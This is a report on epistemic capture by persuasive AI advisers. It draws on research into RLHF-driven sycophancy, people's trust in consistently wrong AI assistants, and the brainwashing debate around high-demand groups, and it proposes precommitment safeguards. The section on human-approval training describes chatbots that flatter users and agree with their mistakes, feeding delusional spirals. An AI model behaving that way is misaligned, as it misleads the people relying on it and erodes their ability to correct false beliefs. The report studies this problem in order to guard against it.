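# Precommitment Safeguards Against Epistemic Capture by Persuasive AI Advisers

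## What epistemic capture is and why people might guard against it in advance

Epistemic capture occurs when one source shapes a person's beliefs and also the standards and contacts they would use to check that source. This report is concerned with capture by AI advisers, which are conversational AI systems that people consult about what to believe or do. One proposed protection is precommitment, in which someone acts now to restrict, delay or penalise a choice they may make later. People already use precommitment to avoid smoking, overeating and being late, but it is less clear whether it can protect their judgement.

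Suppose a woman wants to start a business that repairs bicycles for a monthly fee, and she discusses the idea with a chatbot every evening. In the first month she also asks her sister, who keeps the books for a small firm, and a man who used to run a repair shop. Both doubt that enough people would pay. She types their doubts into the chatbot, and its replies sound more convincing than the doubts did. By the fourth month she has stopped asking either person, because they don't know the details, and she judges each new version of the plan by how favorably the chatbot responds to it. In the sixth month she considers quitting her job.

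Her plan may be a good one, and nobody has set out to cheat her. In the first month, she could have discovered that the adviser was wrong and acted on it, because two people with relevant experience were telling her what they thought and she had spent nothing. By the sixth month, she has lost touch with both and judges quality by the chatbot's approval, so an error would be harder to discover. If she resigns and borrows money, acting on a discovery will also become harder, because her exit cost will have risen. An exit cost is what a person would lose or suffer, or expects to, by leaving a group or giving up an adviser.

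None of this is unique to AI. *Folie à Machine* (2026), an essay by a therapist who writes as DaystarEld, describes a software developer who spends six months reworking a start-up plan, unmoved by his friends' objections about costs and demand. DaystarEld grants that business seminars could have produced the same result, but suspects that chatbots do this to people whom earlier media would not have affected. DaystarEld bases this suspicion on clinical work and personal acquaintances, and acknowledges that nobody is collecting the data that would settle the question.

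### Persuasion, dependence and trust in experts

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could in theory resist. It distinguishes two kinds by their process. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The paper concedes that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good studies on exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session.

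Both words describe what an influencer does, whereas capture describes the condition of the person afterwards. Honest argument can also result in capture. Even if every reason in the chatbot's answers was sound as far as it went, the woman with the bicycle plan would still have no way of learning which reasons were missing. Plenty of manipulation captures nobody. For example, a man whom an advertisement tricks into buying a bad phone finds out within a week and returns it. Undue influence, which is also a legal doctrine, is closer to capture. It overrides or bypasses a person's own judgement, often through dependence, deception or isolation. El-Sayed and colleagues consider long conversations with an AI system a distinct risk because the system can adjust its approach to each reply, and the influence can advance in steps too small to notice.

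Dependence on an AI adviser is more common than capture and often harmless. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) sets three conditions for belief offloading: a person adopts a belief because of an AI system's output, acts on it, and goes on reasoning from it later. The person may feel entirely autonomous throughout, since the conditions concern where the belief came from. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to an expensive shop on its suggestion, and gradually becomes a regular there. The newcomer depends on the chatbot, but this is not capture, because a friend who mentions a cheaper shop could easily correct the belief. Overreliance differs from both. One definition, quoted in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), is following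 an AI system's suggestions when they are wrong and the person would have chosen better alone. That can happen with a single answer and leave every means of correction in place.

People cannot be expected to check everything for themselves. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the old observation that everybody depends on the testimony of others because no one has the time or ability to master every subject. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still ask a second surgeon, look up the complication rate and cancel the operation. The patient's trust is reasonable because none of these checks depends on the first surgeon. Similarly, Marchal and colleagues argue that people should be able to demonstrate an AI system's competence and show when its claims are false.

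### Why capture is hard to notice from inside

A person who suspects capture has to confirm it with their own judgement, which the adviser has been changing. The woman in the example can ask herself whether her plan is sound, but she will apply standards she picked up over six months of conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes a similar danger. A search engine shows rival sources side by side and leaves the user to compare them, whereas a chatbot returns one fluent synthesis. Because an explanation is always available, the user can keep the illusion of understanding while losing the ability to audit what the chatbot tells them.

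In the comments on *Folie à Machine*, a reader suggested that, as a check, anyone who has reached an unusual conclusion with someone else's help should set all the arguments aside and suppose that their current beliefs are exactly what the other party was aiming for. DaystarEld replied that few people know how to do this, and that people gradually lose the habit as each new doubt gets a smooth answer.

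*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how well people notice, unaided, that an AI assistant is unreliable. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whom to trust. The accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Participants who got no such feedback did not learn this. The accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, which the researchers count as equally persuasive.

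The assistant still had considerable influence even when participants received feedback. In the first of the four experiments, participants saw the inaccurate assistant fail four times in a row, yet it persuaded 61% of them to accept its answer to a fifth question, which the researchers had chosen because the participant was unsure of it. Across all versions of the assistant, confidence on that last question rose from 21% to 76% while accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. Participants could say afterwards that the inaccurate assistant was often wrong, but they could not say why, and they rated honest error and deliberate misleading about equally likely.

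These experiments were single sittings with quiz questions, and the participants in the first were students, so nobody in it was captured in the sense used here. But Jones and colleagues found that conversation alone did not expose an adviser's bad record, and that people needed outside feedback. They add that feedback on real decisions, such as those in business, often comes late or is mixed up with the effects of other causes. For example, the bicycle business might take a year to fail, and its owner could then blame the weather.

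People can escape epistemic capture, since they do abandon convictions they have held for years, so the argument that judgement cannot inspect itself is too strong if taken strictly. A captured person usually keeps some judgement, but it is weakest when they most need it, which is a reason to act earlier.

### How training on human approval produces sycophancy

An AI adviser can lead someone into epistemic capture without anyone intending it. The most commonly suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate its user regardless of the truth. Training can encourage it. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then show people pairs of answers to the same message and ask which is better. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores any answer by how likely people are to prefer it, and adjust the language model towards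 answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the people comparing answers tend to prefer those that agree with the user, the reward model will score agreement more highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a lean grows. In an idealised version of the last step, the trained model gives answer *y* to message *x* with probability

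$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where π_base is the model before this step, *r* is the score and β is how hard the training pushes. Say the earlier model endorses a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every endorsing answer scores one point more than every correcting one. With β at 1 the trained model endorses the mistake about 54% of the time, and with β at 2 about 76%. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake beforehand has little for the training to amplify.

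Studies differ on how strongly people prefer agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a weaker preference. Across three datasets of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. But for mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, it reached 23.4 points in one dataset. A small average preference for agreement can therefore coexist with a large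 one in the very conversations where correction matters, and the formula shows how training can enlarge either.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models with and without a user profile placed just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. They used one prepared message at a time, so the result doesn't show what six months of stored conversation would do. The worry is a delusional spiral, in which user and chatbot reinforce each other over repeated exchanges and confidence in a false belief grows. Case reports link some of these spirals to serious harm.

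### Ulysses and the kinds of rule

The standard picture of precommitment comes from the *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, and he has his crew tie him to the mast while they row past with wax in their ears. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter of *Ulysses Unbound*, the social theorist Jon Elster turns the story into a general account in which people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences, and time-inconsistency, the tendency to rank options differently as they draw near. They do this by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing that it exists.

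In an earlier book, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster held that binding oneself requires setting up some causal process in the outside world. A private resolution did not count, because someone whose will has failed before should expect it to fail again. Later usage is looser and distinguishes hard commitments, which are enforced by a penalty, a lock or another person, from soft ones, which rest on a plan, a promise or a reminder. Schelling (1980), in *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, gives everyday examples of both. People who are always late set their watches ahead, which is a soft commitment because they know what they did. Others give a trustworthy friend authority over their calories or cigarettes, which is a hard commitment if the friend holds firm.

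The story of Ulysses and the Sirens is an imperfect match for epistemic capture. Ulysses knew what the danger was and that it would end once the ship had passed, and the song changed what he wanted but not what he would count as evidence. An adviser's influence builds up slowly and has no known end. *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026), an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, begins with the question of how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A person who changes their mind after six months may have learned something rather than been captured. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) describes the same difficulty in designing AI advisers that follow a user's own values. Such an adviser can block real growth if it keeps to the values the user started with, or endorse a lapse if it adopts each new one.

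A rule is therefore safer if it governs procedure, contact or action rather than belief. The woman with the bicycle plan might vow never to believe that the business is worth leaving her job for. If the business then attracts plenty of customers, the vow will keep her from the truth, and if she is captured, she will reason her way round it. Instead, before the first conversation, she could write down how few paying customers would count as failure. She could also agree to show the plan every month to her sister, who would serve as an outside contact, a trusted person she agrees to consult who doesn't depend on the group or the AI adviser. And she could ask her bank to hold any large transfer for a cooling-off period of 30 days, a fixed time in which a decision waits or can be undone without penalty. These rules can work even if nobody knows which of her opinions is correct. The written threshold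 and her sister give her a chance of discovering a mistake, and the delay limits how much she could lose by it. Inoculation works on judgement directly, by showing people weakened examples of persuasive techniques beforehand so that they can resist the real ones.

She can arrange some of this alone, some needs her sister or her bank, and some could come only from a company or a legislature. Rules of that last kind need a different defence. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) reports that he changed his mind about constitutions under the influence of the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also stopped his rowers' ears with wax. A default that a company builds into its chatbot similarly binds users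 who never asked for it.

### Why look at high-demand groups

Chatbots are too new for anyone to have studied their influence over decades. There is a longer record on high-demand groups, which ask for great commitment and control over members' lives. Researchers have studied how people join these groups, why some stay and how others leave, often after years of relying on the group for both beliefs and company. They have also long disagreed about the brainwashing model, the theory that systematic techniques can change beliefs and loyalty while greatly reducing a person's ability to choose otherwise. The comparison with chatbots may also fail. DaystarEld argues in *Folie à Machine* that a chatbot builds its framework together with each user and may have no agenda of its own. We review the evidence on the groups first, then test the comparison against chat logs and case reports.

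## The dispute over brainwashing

The American journalist Edward Hunter, who also worked for the CIA, brought the word "brainwashing" into English around 1950 as a translation of the Chinese *hsi nao*, "wash brain". He used it to explain why some American prisoners in the Korean War seemed to adopt their captors' beliefs. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the same thing can happen to people who are free to leave. The answer affects which safeguards make sense, because someone who has lost the ability to choose needs different help from someone who believed a lie or someone who would leave if leaving were easier.

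### Four models and the people behind them

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme of confession and re-education. Twenty-five were Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons. The other fifteen were Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through it in universities and special colleges rather than prisons, though under a government they could not easily escape. The pressure produced many confessions, but few of the Westerners remained Communists once they were free.

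In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), Lifton listed eight features of the settings that apply this pressure. The group controls what members hear and say, and it stages events to seem spontaneous. It demands purity and constant confession. It treats its doctrine as a science beyond question, uses stock phrases that end discussion, and ranks doctrine above members' own experience. It also claims the right to decide whose life counts. Several of these features, especially the control of what members hear, could also produce epistemic capture.

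The social psychologist Edgar Schein studied American soldiers who had been held prisoner in Korea and then American civilians whom the Chinese had imprisoned. His *Coercive Persuasion* (1961) describes three stages: captors undermine a prisoner's confidence in his old views, supply new ones through interrogators and cellmates, and then reward the change until it becomes stable. The lasting effects were modest here too, since only 21 of several thousand American prisoners in Korea refused to go home. Schein nonetheless thought his model applied wherever physical, social or psychological forces keep a person from leaving. Much of the later dispute is about whether forces other than physical confinement are strong enough to count as coercion.

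Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist at Berkeley, extended the model to religious groups in the 1970s. She held that a group could overcome a recruit's will by persuasion, without force or threats of force. Her evidence came largely from former members, some of whom she examined for lawsuits. The groups had not locked these people up, but deprogrammers had confined some of them. Families hired deprogrammers to seize members and argue with them until they gave up the faith. *Psychiatric Testimony in "Cult" Litigation* (1987) described frequent lawsuits in which people who had joined a group voluntarily claimed effects comparable to those of kidnapping.

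Steven Hassan, a counsellor and former member of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, later arranged similar ideas under the four headings of the BITE model: control of behavior, information, thought and emotion. The model draws on his counselling and his own membership, and captivity is not part of it. As a checklist, it can help a worried relative notice that a group restricts sleep or forbids outside reading. It does not show whether those practices have worked on a particular member, and an army or a monastery would also meet some of its criteria.

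Kent and Lindquist (2019), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, trace much of the later confusion to writers using "brainwashing" for two different things. Some mean a programme of isolation, confession and study, and others mean the state of mind that the programme is supposed to produce. The programme can exist without producing that state of mind, as was mostly the case with the Westerners Lifton studied who had been through the Chinese programme.

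### The task force and its rejected report

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) agreed to a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion, chaired by Singer. Singer (1986), in *Report of the APA Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques*, argued that people harmed by subtle, manipulative techniques were turning up in psychologists' offices and that the profession had not examined these techniques properly. The report went to the APA's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology. According to Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, most board members initially thought it a good report, though some had doubts about its narrow scope.

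Two outside reviewers were much harsher. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa wrote that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion, honest or deceptive, and ought to admit it. He thought the word "brainwashing" explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut sympathised with the task force for having to make recommendations without good data, but found that its anecdotes could not support its conclusions. On 11 May the American Psychological Association (1987) told the task force that the board could not accept the report because it lacked "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach", and that the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

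The board rejected the report without ruling on the theory. Earlier, in February 1987, the American Psychological Association (APA) had joined a group of scholars in an amicus brief, a written argument that outsiders submit to a court. The brief attacked Singer's theory in a case before the Supreme Court of California. In March the APA asked to withdraw. Its motion described its support as premature while the task force was still at work, and endorsed neither side. Fowler and Bigg (1989), reviewing the episode for the APA, confirmed that the reasons were procedural and that the APA had never called the brief inaccurate.

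Later accounts described the rejection in stronger terms. Fowler and Bigg wrote that reviewers had found that the report lacked scientific merit and its supporting studies lacked methodological rigor. A federal judge repeated this in 1990 and gave the wrong date for it. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, published by ICSA, an association critical of such groups, reproduces a statement from a 1997 press conference in Washington that the board had concluded that mind control theories were not part of accepted psychological science. The 1987 memorandum contains no such conclusion. Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe, who sued the APA and lost, also said in their court papers that the decision rejected the theory's scientific validity. The stronger reading suited both critics who wanted to discredit the theory and plaintiffs who wanted to show how badly the APA had treated them.

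### Molko and Fishman

The California case began at a San Francisco bus stop in January 1979. Two strangers invited David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, to dinner with an "international community" of socially concerned people. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. That night he went by van to a farm where lectures, exercise and group discussion filled every day and a member accompanied him everywhere. On the twelfth day someone told him he was with the Unification Church. He was angry, but he stayed, gave the Church $6,000 and later joined formally. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left his bar examination, and after three days in a motel he gave up the Church. Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, told a similar story. She learned the group's identity after 22 days and also stayed.

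Molko and Leal both sued the Church. The Church conceded for the sake of argument that its members had lied, but said the lie no longer mattered because the two were told the truth before they formally joined. Molko and Leal replied that by then they could no longer decide freely. The majority of the Supreme Court of California, in *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), noted that respected authorities disagreed about brainwashing and did not settle the question. It allowed a jury to consider whether the two had lost their independent judgement, but did not find that anyone had brainwashed them.

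The deception troubled the majority. Molko and Leal had thought they were having dinner, whereas a novice who enters a monastery knows to expect intense influence and accepts it. The court allowed claims for fraud and for emotional distress. It also let Molko try to recover his $6,000 gift for undue influence, since a jury might find that the Church had used a dominant psychological position to get it. But it rejected Leal's claim of false imprisonment. She admitted that she could have left at any time, and said she had stayed because she came to believe that her family would otherwise be damned. That fear made it harder for her to leave, but the court held that the Constitution protects the preaching that produced it.

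The majority also weighed other remedies. Making brainwashing a crime could send church members to prison. Letting families remove adults by force would burden religion even more. Requiring informed consent before any attempt at conversion would compel groups to disclose specified information about themselves. The court preferred to let people harmed by deception sue afterwards, which it considered the least restrictive option. The weakness of this remedy is that a person can sue only after being harmed and leaving the group.

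The 1988 *Molko* decision gave little help to people who had not been deceived. In 1989, a California appeals court threw out a brainwashing claim against the Hare Krishna movement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*. The court read *Molko* as requiring proof that the group had physically kept the plaintiff from leaving.

In *United States v. Fishman* (1990), the United States District Court for the Northern District of California decided the narrower question of whether Singer and Ofshe could testify as experts for the defendant, Steven Fishman. Prosecutors had charged Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud, and he pleaded insanity, blaming influence by the Church of Scientology. The rule then in force admitted a scientific theory only if the relevant field generally accepted it. The judge excluded the testimony because equal numbers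 of reputable psychologists and sociologists had written to the court for and against the two experts, and neither the APA nor the American Sociological Association had endorsed their views.

The judge illustrated the difficulty with an example from one of the briefs. Nearly everyone hands over money when a mugger holds a knife to their throat, so an observer can reasonably infer that the threat left them little choice. When a harmless beggar asks, some people give and some don't. Singer and Ofshe claimed that something closer to begging could overcome the will, and that they could identify how much pressure it took for a particular kind of person. The field had no agreed way to measure that. The decision shows a lack of consensus in 1990 but doesn't establish that the theory is false. The judge also rejected the government's argument that Lifton and Schein had considered physical force essential.

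### The critics' case

Most sociologists who studied these groups thought the brainwashing model was wrong. The best-known evidence came from Eileen Barker of the London School of Economics, who studied the Unification Church. In her review of the field, *Religious Movements* (1986), Barker recalls finding that 90% of people at a Unification workshop did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years. A technique that overpowers the will should have recruited and kept more of them.

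Low recruitment and high turnover rule out an irresistible technique, but they are weaker evidence against one that works on only a few people. Most gamblers never ruin themselves, but those who do may not be choosing as freely as everybody else. Turnover figures also don't describe the members who stay, and these are the ones families worry about most.

The critics also distrusted the witnesses. Barker observes that supporters of the model had seldom studied current members and relied on people who had left, especially those who had been deprogrammed. Studies of former members repeatedly found that those who had left on their own were much less critical. Accounts of joining and leaving also become more selective over time. This is a serious problem for Singer's evidence. Molko and Leal, for example, had each spent time with deprogrammers whose purpose was to change their minds about the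 Church. Their accounts could still be true, and the claim that recruiters lied did not rest on Molko's memory alone, because the Church had conceded the lies for the purposes of the motion. Current members are hardly neutral either, so a fair study would follow the same people from before they joined until after they left.

In 1980, the psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins made a more philosophical objection. They argued that people assume one another to have free will but suspend that assumption in extreme cases such as psychosis, and that no observation could show that a convert had lost free will. A theory whose central claim no observation could contradict isn't scientific. The sociologist James Richardson and Brock Kilbourne reached a related conclusion, and Kent and Lindquist list them among the scholars who regard the concept as an ideological weapon. In *Brainwashing*,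 Introvigne (2022) traces the idea back through hypnosis to older beliefs that black magic caused people to adopt deviant faiths. He reports that most scholars of religion reject the concept of brainwashing as pseudoscience.

A theory's disreputable origins do not refute it. The objection about free will does weaken any version of the theory that says brainwashing results in a loss of free will, but it has less force against a version that predicts behavior. Researchers can observe whether people obey when nobody is watching, or whether they panic at the thought of expulsion, without deciding whether their will is free.

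Both camps had personal or professional stakes. Some scholars earned money as expert witnesses. The Unification Church and other movements sponsored academic conferences, and Barker defended attending them. Anthony and Robbins had been involved with the movement around the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba. On the other side, the sociologist Janja Lalich, who defends a version of the brainwashing concept, had spent years in a political cult. Kent and Lindquist argue that such loyalties helped prevent the dispute from being settled on evidence. They are not neutral either, since Kent has long defended the concept.

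The positions have nevertheless moved closer. Barker later interviewed a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed to be a suicide bomber, and concluded that social pressures had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree". Lalich's theory of bounded choice holds that members keep their free will and remain responsible for what they do, but choose from a range of options that the group has narrowed and distorted. She adds that groups seldom use brainwashing during recruitment, which makes Barker's workshop figures much weaker evidence. If it happens later, researchers need to study members who have already joined.

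### Zablocki's exit costs

In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998), the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki rebuilt the theory of brainwashing as a tool for studying why people find it hard to leave religious groups. He proposed asking of members, "What prevents them from leaving?", and treated brainwashing as only one of several things that make leaving harder.

Zablocki first separated how people arrive from what happens to them afterwards. Lifton's prisoners were brought to their cells by force, while members of the Bruderhof, a Christian commune that Zablocki had studied, joined voluntarily. In *Methodological Fallacies in Anthony's Critique of Exit Cost Analysis*, Zablocki (2005) maintains that the two settings could still use similar methods of persuasion. Free entry is therefore weak evidence of how free a member is three years later.

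He then set out the process as a sequence of testable hypotheses. A group combines stress and disorientation with an attractive ideology. The member begins to rely on the group for beliefs and for a repeating cycle of arousal and comfort. At this point the group is still one valued way of living among others, but it later becomes a necessity. The member has an experience like death and rebirth, and comes to see the new convictions as their own and take pride in them.

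The process raises members' exit costs, which Zablocki proposes can be inferred from panic or terror at the prospect of losing their ties to the group. Once leaving is unbearable, it makes sense to comply with almost anything the group asks, and eagerness to believe the leader's justifications makes compliance easier. Zablocki therefore predicts that members will obey even demands they would once have found repugnant, that they will keep obeying for some time after the pressure stops, and that the group will need fewer resources to watch them. It would count against the theory if a group's members obeyed uncritically only during the process, because the prediction of lasting obedience would then fail for that group.

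Anthony attacked the theory in a chapter of more than 100 pages in the 2001 book *Misunderstanding Cults*, which also included a chapter by Zablocki. He charged that the theory was the discredited CIA model under a new name. He argued that phrases such as "exit costs" concealed the old claim that members were involuntarily committed, and that Zablocki had given outsiders no criterion for telling whether they were. He also pointed out that Zablocki had no evidence of lower turnover in the most controlling groups. Anthony thought a minimum test would require both lower turnover and evidence that members wanted to leave while still inside and had great difficulty doing so.

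Zablocki replied in 2005 by breaking the chapter into 98 propositions and asking of each whether it disputed his theory, was relevant to it and was factually correct. He decided that none met all three conditions. As he was marking criticisms of his own work, the score carries little weight, but several of his answers are good. He pointed out that falsifiability is a property of hypotheses and that a concept such as exit cost only needs a measure. He proposed one. If a member says one year that she would leave for $10,000 and the next year that it would take $100,000, her exit cost has risen. Where the costs are emotional, researchers could use questionnaires, as they do for self-esteem or prejudice. They would then compare each person's exit cost before and after the process:

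$$\Delta E = E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}$$

The hypothesis predicts that ΔE is significantly greater than zero. Zablocki grants that researchers may need to control for other influences, and some control seems essential. Suppose the price of leaving rises by $90,000 among members who go through the process, and by $60,000 over the same period among similar people who join an ordinary choir. The process could then account for at most the $30,000 difference.

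Zablocki was right that turnover is a poor measure of how hard a group is to leave. An organisation can lose most of its recruits every year and still keep a stable core who would find leaving almost impossible, so exit costs have to be measured person by person. He also suggested a way to tell agreement from obedience when a group's doctrine is changing fast. When people simply agree, either the leader or a follower may change views first. When they obey uncritically, the leader always changes first and the followers change very soon afterwards.

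But a price does not show why someone wants to stay. The choir member may ask for $100,000 because she loves singing, while the commune member may ask for the same sum because she dreads damnation or has nowhere else to live. Anthony demands evidence that members wanted to leave and could not, which would help to separate the two cases. Zablocki's own definition includes both a dread of leaving and a lasting effect. A useful measure would therefore separately record what people expect to miss and what they fear.

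Anthony also complained that Zablocki's steps could not distinguish brainwashing from sincere religious conversion. Zablocki replied that the distinction matters only to someone who assumes that brainwashing is bad and conversion is good. His reply is consistent, but it means that no one can decide when to interfere from his theory alone. He also set out only to show that the theory is testable, and left the question of how often brainwashing occurs for another debate. Anthony's charge that the theory cannot be falsified is wrong about exit costs, but researchers still need to test the theory.

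### What each view implies for safeguards

If Singer was right that persuasion alone can overpower the will, outsiders have to step in, because the person will not ask for help. The parents of Molko and Leal acted on this view, as did other Californian parents who obtained court orders for custody of their adult children in the Unification Church. An appeals court overturned those orders in 1977, holding that a judge could not decide whether faith or coercion had changed someone without judging the faith itself. Forced intervention also carries a real risk that the rescuers will hold the person captive.

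Precommitment could remove part of the difficulty. Before joining a group or relying on an AI adviser, a person could name a friend who may intervene and the signs that would justify it. These should be visible signs, such as three missed monthly meetings or a plan to give away savings, so that nobody has to judge the person's beliefs. The friend would be acting on the person's own earlier decision, though how much force that decision should have is a separate question.

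If deception causes the harm, disclosure is the natural remedy, but it can come too late. Molko and Leal both stayed after learning who had recruited them. Singer argued that they could no longer respond independently. Zablocki could say that they already had a lot to lose by leaving, and a critic might say that they had come to like the life. All three explanations support telling people, before the first dinner, who is recruiting them. The equivalent for an AI adviser would be telling users at the start who runs it and that it may lean towards agreeing with them.

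If leaving a group is hard, the remedy is to make it easier from the beginning. Members can keep their own savings, somewhere to live and friends outside the group, and the woman with the bicycle plan can keep her job. Critics of the brainwashing model have reason to accept this too, because they stress that members can and do leave, and people leave more easily if they still have somewhere to go.

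| Safeguard | If the will is overridden | If people are deceived | If leaving is costly | If members choose freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by force | May seem necessary | Goes too far | Leaves the costs in place | Violates their choice |
| Early disclosure | Useful before the influence begins | The main remedy | Warns people before costs build up | Informs the choice |
| An outside contact chosen in advance | Can notice a change and act | Can supply missing facts | Keeps a way back open | Does little harm |
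| A delay before large gifts or resignations | Gives others time to act | Gives the truth time to emerge | Stops costs rising quickly | Is a small inconvenience |

Early disclosure, an outside contact and a delay before large commitments are therefore reasonable whichever account is right, though trials would have to show whether they work in practice. The terms of outside contact also matter. Molko's parents flew from Florida and stayed for a week, but they saw him for only a few hours and always with Church members in the room. By then the group had taught him that his parents were agents of Satan. An agreement with an outside contact would have to provide for private meetings and be in place before anyone had given the person a reason to refuse them.

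## Studies of who joins high-demand groups, who stays and how people leave

Most people who meet a high-demand group never join it, and most who join later leave. Designers of safeguards need to know what those who join and stay have in common, and whether they lacked anything a person could arrange in advance, such as a friend outside the group or a job to go back to. Eileen Barker's study of the Unification Church in Britain in the late 1970s is still the most thorough attempt to find out.

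### Barker's count of workshop guests

Barker (2011) recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that the study was suggested by a member of the Church, who was worried about a sociologist planning to lecture on the movement using only press reports and the word of one disaffected former member. It took her about two years to get the terms she wanted. She insisted on independent funding and a complete list of British members, so that she could pick interviewees at random instead of meeting people the Church had chosen. The Church feared that the list might reach journalists or deprogrammers, so it gave her every member's dates of birth and joining but incomplete names.

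Her interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members and comparison groups of outsiders. Field's *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church* lists samples of 224 British members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

The most important part of the study for the dispute over brainwashing was a simple count. Barker followed more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. Barker writes in *In God's Name* that these weekends were cut off from the outside world. Guests had few chances to talk among themselves without a member present, and a member was likely to accompany them even to the bathroom.

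In this count, 90% of the guests did not join, and most of those who did left within two years without any help from deprogrammers. So out of every 1,000 guests, about 100 joined and fewer than 50 were still members two years later. Critics of the brainwashing model rely on these two findings about joining and leaving.

Other writers give different percentages for the same research. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, reports that 4% of guests were full-time members after two years. *The Market for Martyrs* (Iannaccone, 2006) gives higher figures for both joining and staying. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of excerpts, reproduces a third set, which two critics of the brainwashing model took from a later book by Barker.

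| Account | Joined | Still members later |
|---|---|---|
| Barker | 10% | Fewer than half of the joiners after two years |
| Sexton | 10% for more than a week | 4% full-time after two years |
| *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’* | 8% for more than a week | Under 4% after two years |
| Iannaccone | Under 25% for more than a week | 5% full-time after one year |

The figures for staying are compatible, since 50 members in 1,000 could easily fall to 40 in another year. The figures for joining are harder to reconcile. Iannaccone may be counting guests who stayed on for further workshops without committing themselves, but Barker's own figure is 10%. She also calculated that, of everyone who visited one of the Church's centres in 1979, at most 1 in 1,000 was a member by the mid-1980s. Those visitors include people who came once for a cup of tea, so this rate is a poor measure of how persuasive the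 workshops were.

Workshops also differed from place to place. Langone (2005) describes the Church's Californian programme at Booneville as more systematic and effective than others, and says some English members thought the American ones were fanatics. The London figures may therefore understate what happened to people like David Molko, whom the Church recruited in San Francisco. But the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 potential recruits in the United States around the same time, and Barker describes his results as remarkably similar to hers.

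### Whether 4% is a small number

Michael Langone, a psychologist who has long studied and criticised these groups, and others who share his concerns drew the opposite conclusion from Barker's figures. They thought it remarkable that nearly 4% of guests were still in the movement two years after an overnight programme. They pointed out that when the evangelist Billy Graham preached to large crowds, only about 1% of the audience came forward, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, while the Church's recruits became full-time missionaries.

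The comparison makes the workshops look more effective than they were. Barker's guests had already volunteered to spend a weekend with the Church, whereas many people in Graham's audience were probably already churchgoers or had come with a friend. The 40 people who remained also had more than a weekend's contact. Interested guests went on to longer workshops and then lived among members, so the 4% reflects up to two years of influence.

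Neither side could say how many of the same 1,000 people would have joined if the workshop had been full and the Church had sent them home. Some might have, because Barker met a few members who had joined after reading the Church's scripture without attending any workshop. Without that comparison, the 4% membership rate does not measure the workshop's effect.

The same critics compared the groups' methods to a net, which is still a net even if most fish swim through the holes. The image raises the question of whether the people who stayed were different from the start. Barker's total cannot settle this because it is an average. If a share *s* of the guests belongs to each type *g*, and people of that type have a probability *p* of becoming long-term members, the overall rate is

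$$\bar p = \sum_g s_g\, p_g$$

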